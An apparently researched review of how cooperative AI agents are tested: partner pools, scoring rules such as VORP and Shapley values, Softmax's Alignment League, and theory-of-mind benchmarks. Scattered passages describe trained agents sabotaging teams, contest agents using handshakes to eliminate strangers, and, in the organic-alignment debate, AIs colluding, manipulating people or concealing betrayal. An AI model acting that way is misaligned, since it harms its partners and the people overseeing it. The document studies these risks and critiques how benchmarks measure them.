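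Rewarding a partner for the learner's regret can also teach it to sabotage the team. The ROTATE paper gives the example of a robot cook that works well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The robot looks competent with its best-response teammate, which keeps its distance, but a less careful teammate triggers the stop and can then do nothing to save the episode. ROTATE therefore rewards the partner for remaining possible to work with from every situation it reaches in training, including those it reaches only with the learner.

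In a five-round test game, either player could choose a sabotage move that subtracted a point and ended the game. Partners trained only on regret from the start of the episode were almost certain to choose it after more than a third of the 341 possible histories, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it. But training with very cooperative partners wasn't always best. In Counter Circuit, the agents that did best with new partners had trained with partners under only moderate pressure to cooperate.

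Partners built around each candidate's own weaknesses are better for training than for testing. Two candidates will face different partners, so their scores aren't comparable unless both also face a common pool.

### Human data and language models

If the agent will work with people, the tester can fit partners to records of human play. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict what a person did in each situation. It needs enough data, and Wang and colleagues warn in *ZSC-Eval* that such models do not fully mimic people. *JaxAHT* collected 1,299 foraging games from 180 people and trained a partner to earn reward while staying close to the human choices. All 180 people played with bots, so the partner may not behave as people do with each other.

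Language models can supply partners that talk and negotiate, and a tester can change such a partner by rewriting its instructions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024) used language models both to run the agents and to create their text-based worlds, which resemble tabletop role-playing games. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) emphasizes whether agents keep cooperating with unfamiliar partners. But ten characters that run on one model may share most of their habits, in which case the differences between their personalities are superficial. A tester should check whether the characters require different responses from the agent, and record the exact model version, since an update can change every partner at once.

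### Melting Pot's protocol

Melting Pot turns a partner pool into a standard test. The steps, as Leibo and colleagues set them out, are:

1. Designers build a substrate, which is the environment without its agents: the map, the objects and the rules.
2. Researchers train a focal population on the substrate, by any method and for as long as they like. The tested agents come from this population.
3. Designers separately train a background population, which the focal agents never meet in training.
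4. Designers combine the substrate with a background population and decide how many seats each side gets. The result is a scenario, which they hold out for testing.
5. The agents play without further training. The score is the average return of the focal agents only.

In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the test checks whether they still cooperate when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the others' customs. In universalisation mode, one focal policy fills every seat. In Clean Up, for example, a policy that only picks berries may do well among cleaners, but it will run out of berries among its own copies because none of them clean. The test draws each focal agent independently, so a population isn't guaranteed one cleaner for every picker.

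*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) explains how designers make the background agents. They first choose the behaviour they want, such as cleaning the river only while others are cleaning. They then train an agent to follow simple goals that switch at random. After training, a short script chooses the agent's goal based on what happens in the game. Finally, they run each agent for 10 to 30 episodes with other agents and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

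### What happened in the contest

The 2023 contest used four substrates and 51 held-out scenarios. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline, so by the contest's measure their agents generalised to unfamiliar partners. However, the winning entry was a set of hand-written policies, one for each substrate, which could distinguish focal from background players.

Trivedi and colleagues found that the background agents often did badly when the focal agents did well, especially with hand-written entries. In one recording, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared the territory. This resembles a handshake, where agents cooperate with their own kind and attack strangers. The score counted only focal returns, so eliminating the background agent wasn't penalised. The top two teams ranked highest because of their results in a few substrates, and did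 very badly in others.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results using labels for the cooperative skills that each scenario requires, such as reciprocity or following a convention. They estimated the probability that each entry had each skill, and how well it did when a scenario required none of them. The high-ranking entries stood out in scenarios that required none of these skills, while some lower-ranking entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The estimates for single skills are uncertain, because some labels apply to few scenarios and others always occur together. But the overall pattern is consistent with a hand-written entry having won, and suggests that the ranking partly measured general competence.

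### Checking a pool

*JaxAHT* shows how to check partners before using them. Its test pool combines hand-written partners, partners derived from human play, and partners trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, BRDiv, a successor to BRDiv, or CoMeDi.

To check the partners' quality, the researchers trained a new agent with each partner alone. They then paired all of these agents with all of the partners and recorded the highest return that any agent achieved with each partner. This return was close to the maximum for some partners and much lower for others. A partner with a low figure may be hard to learn with rather than weak, because agents trained with varied pools sometimes beat these estimates.

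The same pairings form a cross-play matrix, with a row for each partner and a column for each best response. If partners need different responses, scores are high on the diagonal, where each partner meets its own best response, and lower elsewhere. The results generally followed this pattern, but some blocks off the diagonal also had high scores, especially among partners of the same type. Partners in these blocks partly duplicate each other, so an average over the pool gives their shared strategy extra weight.

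Two partners could also behave almost identically and still seem to need different responses, if each response is so brittle that a small change makes it fail. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to identify which pair of partner and best response had played an episode, using the record of that episode. In Coordination Ring, the network's representations of the different pairs were largely separate. But the record includes both players, so the network could identify a pair from a distinctive best response even if the partner's behaviour was ordinary. Pairing every partner with the same teammate would be a stricter test.

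A saboteur could pass all of these checks, because it scores highly with its own best response, fails with other responses, and has a handshake that makes it easy to recognise. To catch it, a tester can pair it with its best response, starting from situations that arise with strangers, as ROTATE does in training, and see whether the team can still recover.

### Keeping training, tuning and test partners apart

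Researchers need a third set of partners for tuning (choosing settings such as the learning rate). *JaxAHT* tried 140 combinations of settings for most methods on each task. Suppose all 140 had a true score of 0.60, and chance varied each measured score with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured score would be about 0.73 on average, but the combination that achieved it would still average 0.60 with new partners. *JaxAHT* therefore uses partners that appear in neither training nor the test to choose the settings.

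The Melting Pot contest was less strict. For ten days, teams could adjust their entries after seeing their scores on 12 scenarios that were also among the 51 in the final. The teams never saw the background agents' code, but they could still learn what worked from repeated scores. Ranking the teams only on the other 39 scenarios would have avoided this problem.

Holding out individual policies for testing isn't enough if the same method also produced the partners used in training or tuning. *ZSC-Eval* warns about this, and *ROTATE* reports a likely example. In its experiments, Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with test partners from ordinary training runs, and it makes its own training partners the same way. *JaxAHT* has a milder version of the problem. Its tuning partners come from four methods that also supplied test partners, so only the hand-written and human-derived test partners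 are of kinds not used in tuning.

The experiment by Strouse and colleagues shows how to distinguish generalisation from familiarity. Their agent made 8.6 deliveries with untrained test partners, partly because it had practised with near-copies of them in its training pool. It made 10.6 with a model of human play, and familiarity can't explain that score because the agent had trained without human data. A rival agent scored lower with the same model, even though it had trained with a similar one. The researchers had built the two models from separate halves of their human games.

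A tester can get the same kind of evidence by holding out one whole source of partners from training and reporting the agent's score with those partners separately. An average over the whole pool can hide a failure with the one unfamiliar kind of partner behind a large gain with the familiar kinds.

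## Forming mixed teams and scoring one member

A team's score depends on all its members, so an agent may score well only because its partners are always strong, or badly because its partners were too weak for any agent to help. To score one agent, a tester has to place it in many different teams and measure how its presence changes their scores.

### Drawing the teams

If a tester assigns partners at random, each candidate gets a similar mix of strong and weak partners over many episodes. Any lasting difference between two candidates' team scores then comes from the candidates. Researchers who study human teams assign people at random for the same reason. Twenty policies can form 190 pairs, and a tester can often run them all. The same twenty can form 4,845 teams of four, so for larger teams testers usually run a random sample.

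The tester should also give every candidate the same maps and rotate candidates through the seats, because one starting position may be easier than another. If a candidate fills two of the four seats, each copy has the other as one of its three teammates, so the score partly measures self-play.

### Average cross-play return

The simplest score for policy i is its average return with the n other policies in the pool:

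X(i) = (1/n) Σₚ J(i, p)

Here J(i, p) is the expected return when i plays with partner p, averaged over both ways of seating them. The table gives these returns for four imaginary policies:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

A and B share a convention, and C has a different one. D has no convention and adapts to its partner by watching it. This takes a little time, and two copies of D lose even more time watching each other, so D scores 7 points in self-play while the others each score 10. But D has the best cross-play average, 8, compared with 6.67 each for A and B and 4 for C.

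The average depends on how often each partner appears. *JaxAHT* gives every test partner equal weight, as is usual, but in practice some kinds of partner may be more common than others. If 90% of partners followed A's convention and the rest followed C's, A would average 9.2 and D would still average 8, so A would be the better choice.

Confidence intervals need care for a similar reason. *JaxAHT* calculates them by resampling the results for each partner separately. The intervals therefore show how much the average might change if the researchers repeated the training runs, but not how much it might change with a different set of partners, which is often the larger uncertainty when the pool is small.

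### Return relative to the best response

Raw averages penalise a candidate for meeting partners with whom nobody can do well. To correct for this, *JaxAHT* divides each return by the return of the best response to the same partner, a method it takes from *ZSC-Eval*:

N(i) = (1/n) Σₚ J(i, p) / J(BR(p), p)

Suppose no policy can score more than 10 with A, B or C, or more than 8 with D. Then A gets 1 with B, 0.2 with C and 1 with D, an average of 0.73. D gets 0.8 with each of the others, and C averages 0.47.

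The weak point of this score is its denominator, the return of a best response to the partner. Nobody can calculate an exact best response in a large task, so researchers train an agent with the partner and use its return as an estimate. *JaxAHT* found that these estimates are often too low. Agents trained with varied partners sometimes did better than any specialist trained with a single partner.

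*JaxAHT* attributes this to transfer, since some partners are hard to learn with from scratch and practice with others helps. Training time may also have contributed. Each specialist trained for 10 million steps, while the agents in the main comparison trained for at least 30 million, though they divided these among many partners.

Underestimating the best return with a partner inflates the scores of everyone who plays with that partner, and it can change the ranking. Suppose the true best return is 10 with each of two partners. Agent A gets returns of 4 and 6 with them, and agent B gets 2 and 9. Dividing each return by the best return with that partner and averaging the results puts B ahead by 0.55 to 0.50. If the tester estimates the best return with the first partner at 5, A moves ahead by 0.70 to 0.65.

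In its comparison of methods, *JaxAHT* raised each estimate to the best return any agent achieved with that partner. This reduces the error but makes the scale depend on which agents have been tested. If a stronger agent raises an estimate, earlier agents' scores fall, so testers should publish the estimates alongside the scores. Estimation error also affects training methods such as BRDiv and ROTATE, which use estimated best responses to create partners.

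Ratios also require a meaningful zero. Adding 10 points to every score in the example would not change the task, but it would raise D's result from 0.80 to 0.90. Where scores can be negative, as in the redesigned Overcooked, regret is safer because it is a difference instead of a ratio.

### Value over replacement policy

Value over replacement policy (VORP) estimates how much a team gains by including the candidate instead of another member of the pool. It is named after the baseball statistic value over replacement player.

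VORP(i) = average score of teams with i − average score of teams without i

With A, B and C as the pool, the teams without D score 10, 2 and 2, an average of 4.67. Teams with D average 8, so its VORP is 8 − 4.67 = +3.33. The next table takes each policy in turn as the candidate, with the other three as its pool:

| Policy | Self-play | Average cross-play | Relative to best response | VORP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
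| A | 10 | 6.67 | 0.73 | +0.67 |
| B | 10 | 6.67 | 0.73 | +0.67 |
| C | 10 | 4.00 | 0.47 | −4.67 |
| D | 7 | 8.00 | 0.80 | +3.33 |

If we replace C with E, a policy that shares A's convention, and D also scores 8 with E, then every team without D scores 10 and D's VORP is 8 − 10 = −2. D still behaves the same way and averages 8, but this pool has no disagreement for an adaptable member to overcome. A VORP is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the pool, and VORPs from different pools are not comparable.

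If all the candidates join the same fixed pool, VORP ranks them in the same order as their average returns, because it subtracts the same number from each. It also adds a zero point, so a positive value means that teams from this pool do better with the candidate than without it.

The tester also has to decide whether a team without the candidate may contain two copies of one policy. If the tester fills each seat with an independent draw from A, B and C, some teams will contain copies, which raises the average without D to 6.44 and lowers D's VORP to +1.56.

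A positive VORP doesn't have to come from teamwork either. Suppose four agents work in separate corners of a factory and each makes three parts. Replacing one of them with a candidate that makes five raises the total from 12 to 14, for a VORP of +2, even if the candidate pays no attention to the others.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides one team's score among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time, in every possible order. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score changes when it joins:

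φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the size of the team, S runs over every group of members that excludes i (including the empty group), |S| is the number of agents in the group, and v(S) is the group's score on its own.

The cook from the first section delivers five soups alone, the slow partner delivers four alone, and together they deliver ten. The slow partner adds 4 soups if it joins first and 10 − 5 = 5 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 4.5, and the cook's is 5.5. The fast partner delivers eight soups alone, but only seven with the cook. It adds 8 if it joins first and 7 − 5 = 2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5 and the cook's is 2.

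Shapley values always add up to the team's score, so they are useful for dividing credit within a fixed team but less useful for choosing a teammate. The fast partner has a value of 5 and the slow one 4.5, even though the cook's team delivers three fewer soups with the fast partner, because half the weight in the calculation goes to what a partner can do alone. If neither agent can score alone, the method splits the points equally, so A and D would get 4 each for their 8 points, whichever of them adapted.

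The calculation also requires a score for every possible group: 1,024 groups for ten agents and more than a million for twenty. Testers can instead estimate the value from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join. They still have to decide whether to remove a missing agent from the environment, leave it there idle, or replace it with another agent. This choice affects every agent's credit because, for example, an idle agent can block a corridor.

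### Ratings and votes

Organisers of competitions often want a single ranking. Elo ratings, which come from chess, predict how often one player beats another. If i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted probability that i wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. Teammates do not beat each other, so in a cooperative test the organiser has to construct the contests. One way is to give two candidates the same partner in turn and count the higher team score as a win.

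Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, show that Elo can fail to rank first an agent that beats every other agent head-to-head. In their example, two ballots rank three agents X, Y, Z, and three ballots rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each rival on three of the five ballots, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But Elo puts X first, because X beats Y on every ballot and so wins 7 of the 15 pairwise contests, while Z wins 6.

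Voting methods can avoid this. In a test of teamwork, each partner can supply a ballot that ranks the candidates by how well they did with that partner. The Kemeny–Young method then chooses the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences on the ballots. In the example, the order Z, X, Y contradicts four preferences, while X, Y, Z contradicts six. Checking every order soon becomes impractical, since ten agents can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

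Lanctot and colleagues approximate the method by giving each agent a rating and adjusting the ratings to reduce the contradictions. In simulated contests among 20 agents, their ratings came closest to the true order when at least 59% of the pairs had never met, which is common in large leagues. The gain was small on records of the seven-player board game Diplomacy, where their ratings misordered about 8.1 of the 21 pairs of players in a typical game, compared with 8.34 for Elo.

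Voting works even when partners' scores are on different scales, so the organiser can avoid estimating best responses, but it ignores how much better one candidate is than another. Suppose A, B and C each rank three new candidates: one that shares A's convention, one that shares C's, and one that adapts like D. A and B each score 10 with the first candidate and 8 with the adaptable one, while C scores 2 with the first and 8 with the adaptable one. The first candidate wins the vote by two to one, although its average score is 7.33 and the adaptable candidate's is 8. If a failed partnership has serious consequences, the vote picks the wrong candidate.

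### When no order is right

Majority comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose one partner ranks three candidates X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Then two of the three partners rank X above Y, two rank Y above Z, and two rank Z above X. Any overall ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities.

Alqithami (2026), in *Soft Tournament Equilibrium*, treats finding the leading set as a separate question from ranking the candidates. One such set, the top cycle, contains every candidate that can reach all the others through a chain of majority wins. Another, the uncovered set, excludes a candidate if some rival beats both that candidate and everyone that candidate beats. If a fourth candidate, W, beats X but loses to Y and Z, it belongs to the top cycle, because W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats Z. The uncovered set excludes W, because Z beats both W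 and X, the only candidate W beats.

Missing matches can leave these sets undetermined. If X beats Y and Y beats Z but X has never met Z, the leaders could be X alone or all three. Alqithami trained models to infer the sets from noisy, incomplete comparisons, but in a test with 24 alternatives the models recovered the exact set only 1.16% of the time. Running the missing matches is better when the organiser has the resources.

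Rankings by average score never form cycles, because averaging treats a point as worth the same whichever partner it was earned with. The organiser should be prepared to defend that assumption.

### Near-copies in the pool

In the four-policy example, D averages 8 and A averages 6.67. If someone adds a near-copy of A to the pool, A scores 10 with that copy, which raises A's average to 7.5. A second near-copy brings A level with D, and a third raises A's average to 8.33. Anyone who can submit several versions of a policy can therefore raise its ranking without making the policy any better.

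Some voting methods are clone-consistent, meaning that near-copies of a candidate cannot change which kind of candidate wins. This only partly protects the ranking here, because the copies are also partners and each new partner adds a ballot. A better remedy is to group policies that get similar scores with every partner and give each group equal weight. The organiser must then decide how similar two policies must be to count as one, preferably before seeing the ranking.

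### The Alignment League Benchmark

Softmax, a San Francisco company founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, built a public competition around random teams and VORP. *The Alignment League Benchmark*, from Softmax, describes a suite of games that measure how well an agent aligns with others, which Softmax defines as working towards shared goals when the agent only partly knows the others' goals and behaviour. Participants submit policies, and the benchmark draws mixed teams at random to measure which policies improve their teams. Softmax planned to add human players later.

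The first game was Cogs vs Clips. In January 2026, Softmax's *CoGames*, the benchmark's software package, contained a version about production. Agents called Cogs gathered carbon, oxygen, germanium and silicon on an asteroid, managed their energy, and used shared machines to assemble objects called HEARTs. They also had to defend their work from a hostile swarm called the Clips. Each agent saw only part of the map and earned reward only when it made a HEART.

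The Cogs could communicate only by moving and by showing emotes, such as a heart or a pair of circling arrows. The rules give emotes no fixed meaning, so policies need a convention or have to work out what a partner means. Because successes were rare early in training, Softmax also supplied easier variants. In one, a heart needed just one unit of each resource. In another, agents earned bonuses for gaining hearts and carrying varied supplies.

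The later version in Softmax's *CoGames* was about territory. Teams captured and defended junctions, and agents earned reward at every step in proportion to the territory they controlled. An agent picked up equipment that gave it one of four roles:

- Miners supplied resources.
- Aligners captured neutral junctions.
- Scramblers disrupted junctions that the Clips held, so that Aligners could take them.
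- Scouts were the fourth role.

Capturing or disrupting a junction used up a heart. Softmax says that no single role can succeed alone, so the work must be split between roles. But one agent might still succeed by changing equipment to switch roles, and a team might divide the roles by a fixed rule. A solo run and a run with preassigned roles would test these possibilities.

### Seasons and eliminations

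The competition ran in seasons. At first, each season had a qualifying pool for new submissions and a competition pool for policies that scored above a threshold. In both, policies played with others from the same pool, and VORP was the main score.

The quick-start instructions told newcomers to upload a starter policy under their own name and enter it in a running season. If many did, the qualifying pool would have contained many near-copies of that policy, which would have favoured submissions that worked well with it.

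A later edition of Softmax's *CoGames* offered permanent "freeplay" seasons with indicative scores, as well as team tournaments. A tournament began with play-in matches, then formed teams from the survivors and removed the weaker teams or policies in stages. Scoring rules differed between seasons, so scores from different seasons may not be comparable.

Eliminating policies can also remove the advantage of being adaptable. In the four-policy example, C has the lowest cross-play average and would be eliminated first. A and B would then average 9 and D would average 8, so D would be eliminated next, even though it had been the best of the four. This example is hypothetical, and Softmax's tournaments may have preserved several conventions. An organiser could check by recording which kinds of partners remain at each stage.

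### Does success require theory of mind?

Softmax claims that in Cogs vs Clips "success requires theory of mind" because agents have to infer their teammates' goals from limited signals, make their own intentions easy to read, and adapt when teammates or conditions change. The benchmark description includes no experiment to support this claim.

The design makes the claim plausible because agents see only part of the map and cannot explain themselves in words. But the StarCraft battles in SMAC also had hidden information, and agents that saw neither teammates nor enemies still won on several maps. In Cogs vs Clips, a policy might do well by following a simple rule such as "take the role that nobody nearby has", which requires reacting to teammates' equipment but not representing what they believe. A faster miner could also earn a positive VORP through individual skill.

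The package already had what a basic check needed, including rule-based and learned policies and a command that measured a policy's value against a chosen pool. Softmax could have compared the rule-based policies with the best learned ones, then run the learned ones again with teammates' emotes and movements hidden. If the scores had barely changed, the policies would not have needed to read their teammates to succeed. If the scores had dropped, the policies would have been using information about teammates, but they might still have been just reacting to visible behaviour. Showing theory of mind would also require situations in which a teammate holds a false belief, for example about who controls a junction it can no longer see.

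### From CoGames to Coworld

By May 2026 Softmax had replaced its package, *cogames* (2026), with a new platform called Coworld. The package is now an empty placeholder with directions for moving some of the old code. Softmax did not transfer the command-line tools, the policies or the built-in game settings, which it describes as tied to infrastructure that no longer exists. Researchers therefore cannot rerun an early season on the system that produced its results.

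A Coworld is a game that developers package so that Softmax can host it and score it in a league. Cogs vs Clips is now a Coworld, and Softmax's *Play Cogs vs Clips Daily* explains how to enter its daily league. Each round on the main ladder has a fixed batch of matchups, and the record of each game lists the exact version of every policy that played. Softmax also runs double-elimination bracket tournaments and lets users request controlled batches of games outside the league. These batches are the most useful for research because users can choose the partners and keep them fixed while comparing candidates.

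Softmax's new game *Trick-Taking* addresses a weakness of random teams. Four players controlled by language models play card games such as Spades and Euchre without talking. The server assigns new partnerships every episode, so a policy cannot arrange to play with its own copy and benefit from a secret signal. A policy could still recognise a near-copy that someone had entered separately.

### The debate about organic alignment

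The competition is part of a larger programme. Softmax's *Align to flourish* defines organic alignment as a process in which members of an interdependent group come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing. It mainly compares such a group to the cells of a body, which do different jobs but depend on the same organism. Softmax contrasts organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. It argues that obedience fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and that this becomes more likely as the AI becomes more capable than whoever controls it.

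*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), a Softmax essay, argues for training agents in groups. It starts from an online poll in which everyone survives if most people press blue, but only those who pressed red survive if most press red. Language models that answered quickly often chose blue, while models that reasoned at length more often chose red, because red is safe for the individual whatever others do. Agarwal warns that small changes in wording can change the answers, so the poll is weak evidence of how models would behave. The essay's stronger argument is an analogy. Models became much better at programming when they trained on tasks with checkable results, and social reasoning may need similar practice with other agents.

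One objection is that this work may mainly advance capabilities. An agent that has learned to predict others and coordinate with them is more useful, but it can also use those skills to manipulate people or collude with other AIs. Softmax describes its plan as "capabilities growth that leads with organic alignment the whole way". The scores cannot show whether alignment is leading, because an agent that cares about its partners gets the same VORP as one that cooperates only because cooperating benefits it.

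In the discussion of *Alignment first intelligence later*, one reader wanted AI that accepts correction and follows a precise specification, and could not see how group simulations would produce it. A defender of the approach agreed that they would not, but argued that any fixed specification eventually fails in situations its writers did not foresee. Another reader worried that AIs aligned with each other might come to see humans as parasites on the group.

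Agarwal concedes part of this, noting that bodies get cancer, that human societies have practised slavery, and that in a world of many AIs, agents could learn to betray and conceal faster than anyone can respond. Agarwal argues that such a world may arrive anyway, so agents should learn to cooperate in it. That is a reason to study cooperation, but it does not show that agents trained in Softmax's games will keep cooperating when betrayal benefits them more. A direct test would place trained agents in a new game where they could gain by betraying their partners without being caught, and count how often they do.

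## Testing belief modelling through action

An agent can earn a positive VORP through speed or skill alone, so a test of belief modelling needs a task in which the right action depends on what another agent knows. Animal researchers had to design such tasks early on because chimpanzees cannot answer the questions in the Sally-Anne test.

### Choosing food by what a rival has seen

In a competitive feeding experiment, a dominant animal and a subordinate that will not challenge it for food wait in cages on opposite sides of a room. An experimenter places a large and a small treat in the room while the subordinate watches, and opens or closes the dominant's door to control what the dominant sees. When the experimenter releases both animals, the subordinate does best by going to the largest treat that the dominant will leave alone.

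Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental design and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, describe four standard conditions:

| Condition | What the dominant sees | Better choice for the subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The placing of the treats | Small treat |
| Uninformed | Nothing | Large treat |
| Control misinformed | The placing, then a swap | Small treat |
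| Misinformed | The placing, but not the swap | Large treat |

The misinformed condition resembles the Sally–Anne test, because the dominant will look for the large treat where it used to be.

However, an animal could choose correctly in all four conditions by taking the large treat only if the dominant's door was closed the last time anyone touched the food. It could learn this rule without any idea that the dominant has beliefs. Michelson and colleagues give a similar example from the wild, where scrub-jays often move their hidden food if a rival watched them hide it. The jays may understand what the rival knows, but they would do equally well by moving the food whenever a rival's head had pointed towards it.

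Computer versions of the experiment face the same objection. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), a subordinate agent in a grid world gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant agent can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see. To tell these cases apart, the subordinate has to combine the dominant's position, the direction it faces and the position of the food. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018) reports that the trained agent usually made the right choice. The agent had learned about lines of sight, but its reward depended only on what the dominant could see at that moment, so it never had to consider what the dominant remembered or falsely believed.

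### Conditions that rule out simple rules

The psychologists Penn and Povinelli accept behaviour as evidence of theory of mind only if the animal had to infer mental states to produce it. They proposed a stricter version of competitive feeding, which Michelson and colleagues implemented in a grid world called Standoff. The subject first learns to fetch food alone, then learns to leave food to a dominant rival, and then takes the test. The test uses several boxes and at least eight scenarios, which differ in what the experimenter places, moves or removes and in what the rival sees.

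The rule about the door fails in these variations. If the experimenter places the large treat in full view and then places the small one while the dominant's door is closed, an agent following the rule would take the large treat, even though the dominant knows where it is.

Standoff also prevents other shortcuts. The rivals are scripted puppets that remember where they saw treats, so changing what a puppet sees changes its behaviour predictably. The puppet and the subject both choose their routes behind curtains, so the subject can't just watch where the puppet goes. With n boxes, the large treat has to be worth more than n times the small one, or always taking the small treat can become a good strategy.

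A subject could still pass by labelling each event "seen" or "unseen" without tracking which rival saw it. To prevent this, the tester can add several puppets, block their views at different times, and release only one of them. The subject then has to remember what that puppet saw.

One rule still works after all of this, which is to avoid the box where this rival last saw the large treat. Like the rule in the box task about a tool that moves while the partner is away, it requires a record of what the rival saw, separate from the record of where things are. With such a record, an agent can do most of what people expect a belief about a belief to make possible. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that an agent tracks what others have seen, though it doesn't settle whether the agent has a concept of mind.

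Penn and Povinelli also proposed an experiment that tests for this last rule. The subject tries on several visors and discovers which ones it can see through. It then has to judge what an experimenter wearing one of them can see. Since the subject has never watched anybody behave while wearing a visor, it can only reason from its own experience. Standoff cannot run this experiment, which needs a first-person view and memory that lasts across sessions. Michelson and colleagues did not test any learning agents in Standoff, so they do not show how hard its scenarios are.

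### SymmToM: everyone tracks everyone

Competitive feeding has one subject and scripted rivals, whereas in SymmToM, the grid world where agents earn reward for exchanging pieces of information, every agent has to track what all the others know. Sclar and colleagues compared agents without memory, agents with a general-purpose memory, and agents with a built-in table of who knows what. An agent with the table can easily update it after hearing an exchange, but has to guess what was said when two others meet out of earshot. One version of this agent assumed that nothing was said, another assumed that each agent said whatever would earn the most reward, and a third learned to estimate what was said.

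Agents with memory earned about 60% more than agents without it, and the best of the table versions earned 42% more than agents with general-purpose memory. "Oracle" agents, which always knew what everyone else knew, earned 127% more than memoryless agents. Knowing what other agents knew clearly helped in this game. But when there were more pieces of information than agents, the simple scripted team beat even the oracle agents by an average of 92%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from agents failing to learn well where to go and what to say, even when they had perfect knowledge of what the others knew.

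Sclar and colleagues also set up situations in which they controlled every agent except one. In the simplest, the agent had to remember what it had heard. In another, it had to infer what two agents out of earshot had told each other. In a test of second-order theory of mind, it had to predict where another agent would go to look for information. The trained agents generally failed the first two tests but passed the second-order test about 75% of the time.

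Second-order reasoning is unlikely to be easier than remembering what one has heard. Sclar and colleagues suspect that the other agent's movements gave the tested agent useful feedback, which could have let it pass without the reasoning the test was meant to require. These agents were all small networks from 2022, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the same problem can affect any test named after an order of theory of mind.

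### EnactToM: household tasks with private information

In May 2026, Juneja and colleagues released EnactToM, which tests language models in simulated homes. It has 300 tasks, most for three agents. The agents share one goal in every task, and in half the tasks they also have private side goals.

Each task's goal combines physical facts with statements about knowledge. Kₐ(φ) means that agent a knows fact φ, either because it observed φ or because another agent reported it. The tasks nest these statements up to three layers deep. For example, if φ is "the bowl is on the table", then Kₐ(K_b(φ)) means that agent a knows that agent b knows the bowl is there.

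Agents also receive secrets, such as which rooms they cannot enter or which cabinet is the right one. Every task limits the number of messages, and 57% also limit who can write to whom. The secrets contain facts but no advice on how to coordinate. When the researchers let the secrets include advice, such as whom to ask and whom to tell, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

In one task, the team has to move a picture frame from a closet to cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Agent 0 knows which cabinet is right but cannot enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows where the frame is but cannot enter the closet. Agent 2 knows neither fact. Agent 0 should report the cabinet number immediately, but in the recorded run it spent 15 turns on other jobs first. Meanwhile, agent 1 guessed cabinet 40, and agent 2 put the frame there. By the time agent 0 sent the right number, agent 2 had no messages left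 and the episode was nearly over.

An AI coding agent writes the tasks, starting with the formal goal, and each task then goes through several checks:

- A program confirms that the objects exist and that the goal has the requested number of knowledge layers.
- A planning program searches for a solution. It treats knowledge as a marker that an agent gets by seeing a fact or by receiving a message, and each message uses up part of the sender's allowance.
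- Two language models grade the task on eight criteria, such as whether every agent is necessary, and both have to approve it.
- Agents attempt the task with all the secrets revealed. Without this full-information run, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even for agents that knew everything.

The researchers also inspected 50 tasks by hand, and 49 had the right number of layers. But the planner can read every secret, so its solution does not show that agents who know only their own secrets could solve the task. A test with human teams would be more convincing.

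A task counts as solved if all its physical goals hold at the end. The knowledge goals do not affect this score and instead become questions that the agents answer after the episode, such as what agent 2 would say about cabinet 31. The number of knowledge layers therefore describes the questions, and the physical task may require fewer layers. In one audited failure, an agent opened a fridge but never told its teammates. Juneja and colleagues classify this as a breakdown in the chain of knowledge, but the fridge was open, so the silence alone could not have made the team fail that goal.

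### What the score of zero shows

Each model attempted each task three times, and the main score counts only the tasks it solved all three times. On the hard half of the benchmark, all seven models scored 0.0% but averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but cannot reliably use it.

The two headline figures use different rules, however. The 45.0% is an average over single attempts. The next table uses single attempts throughout:

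| Model | Standard: solved | Standard: answered | Hard: solved | Hard: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
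| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the hard tasks, the fair comparison is 5.2% against 45.0%, or 0.0% against 16.4% if both scores require three successes in a row. The gap is large either way. The 0.0% adds little to the 5.2%, because a model that succeeds in 5.2% of attempts would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 7,000 if every task were equally difficult.

Each half of the benchmark contains 150 tasks, but the overall three-run scores are all multiples of 2.5% and the standard errors match 120 attempts, so each model's score must come from only 40 tasks. With 40 tasks, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Some attempts are missing for three of the models, and the researchers counted these as failures.

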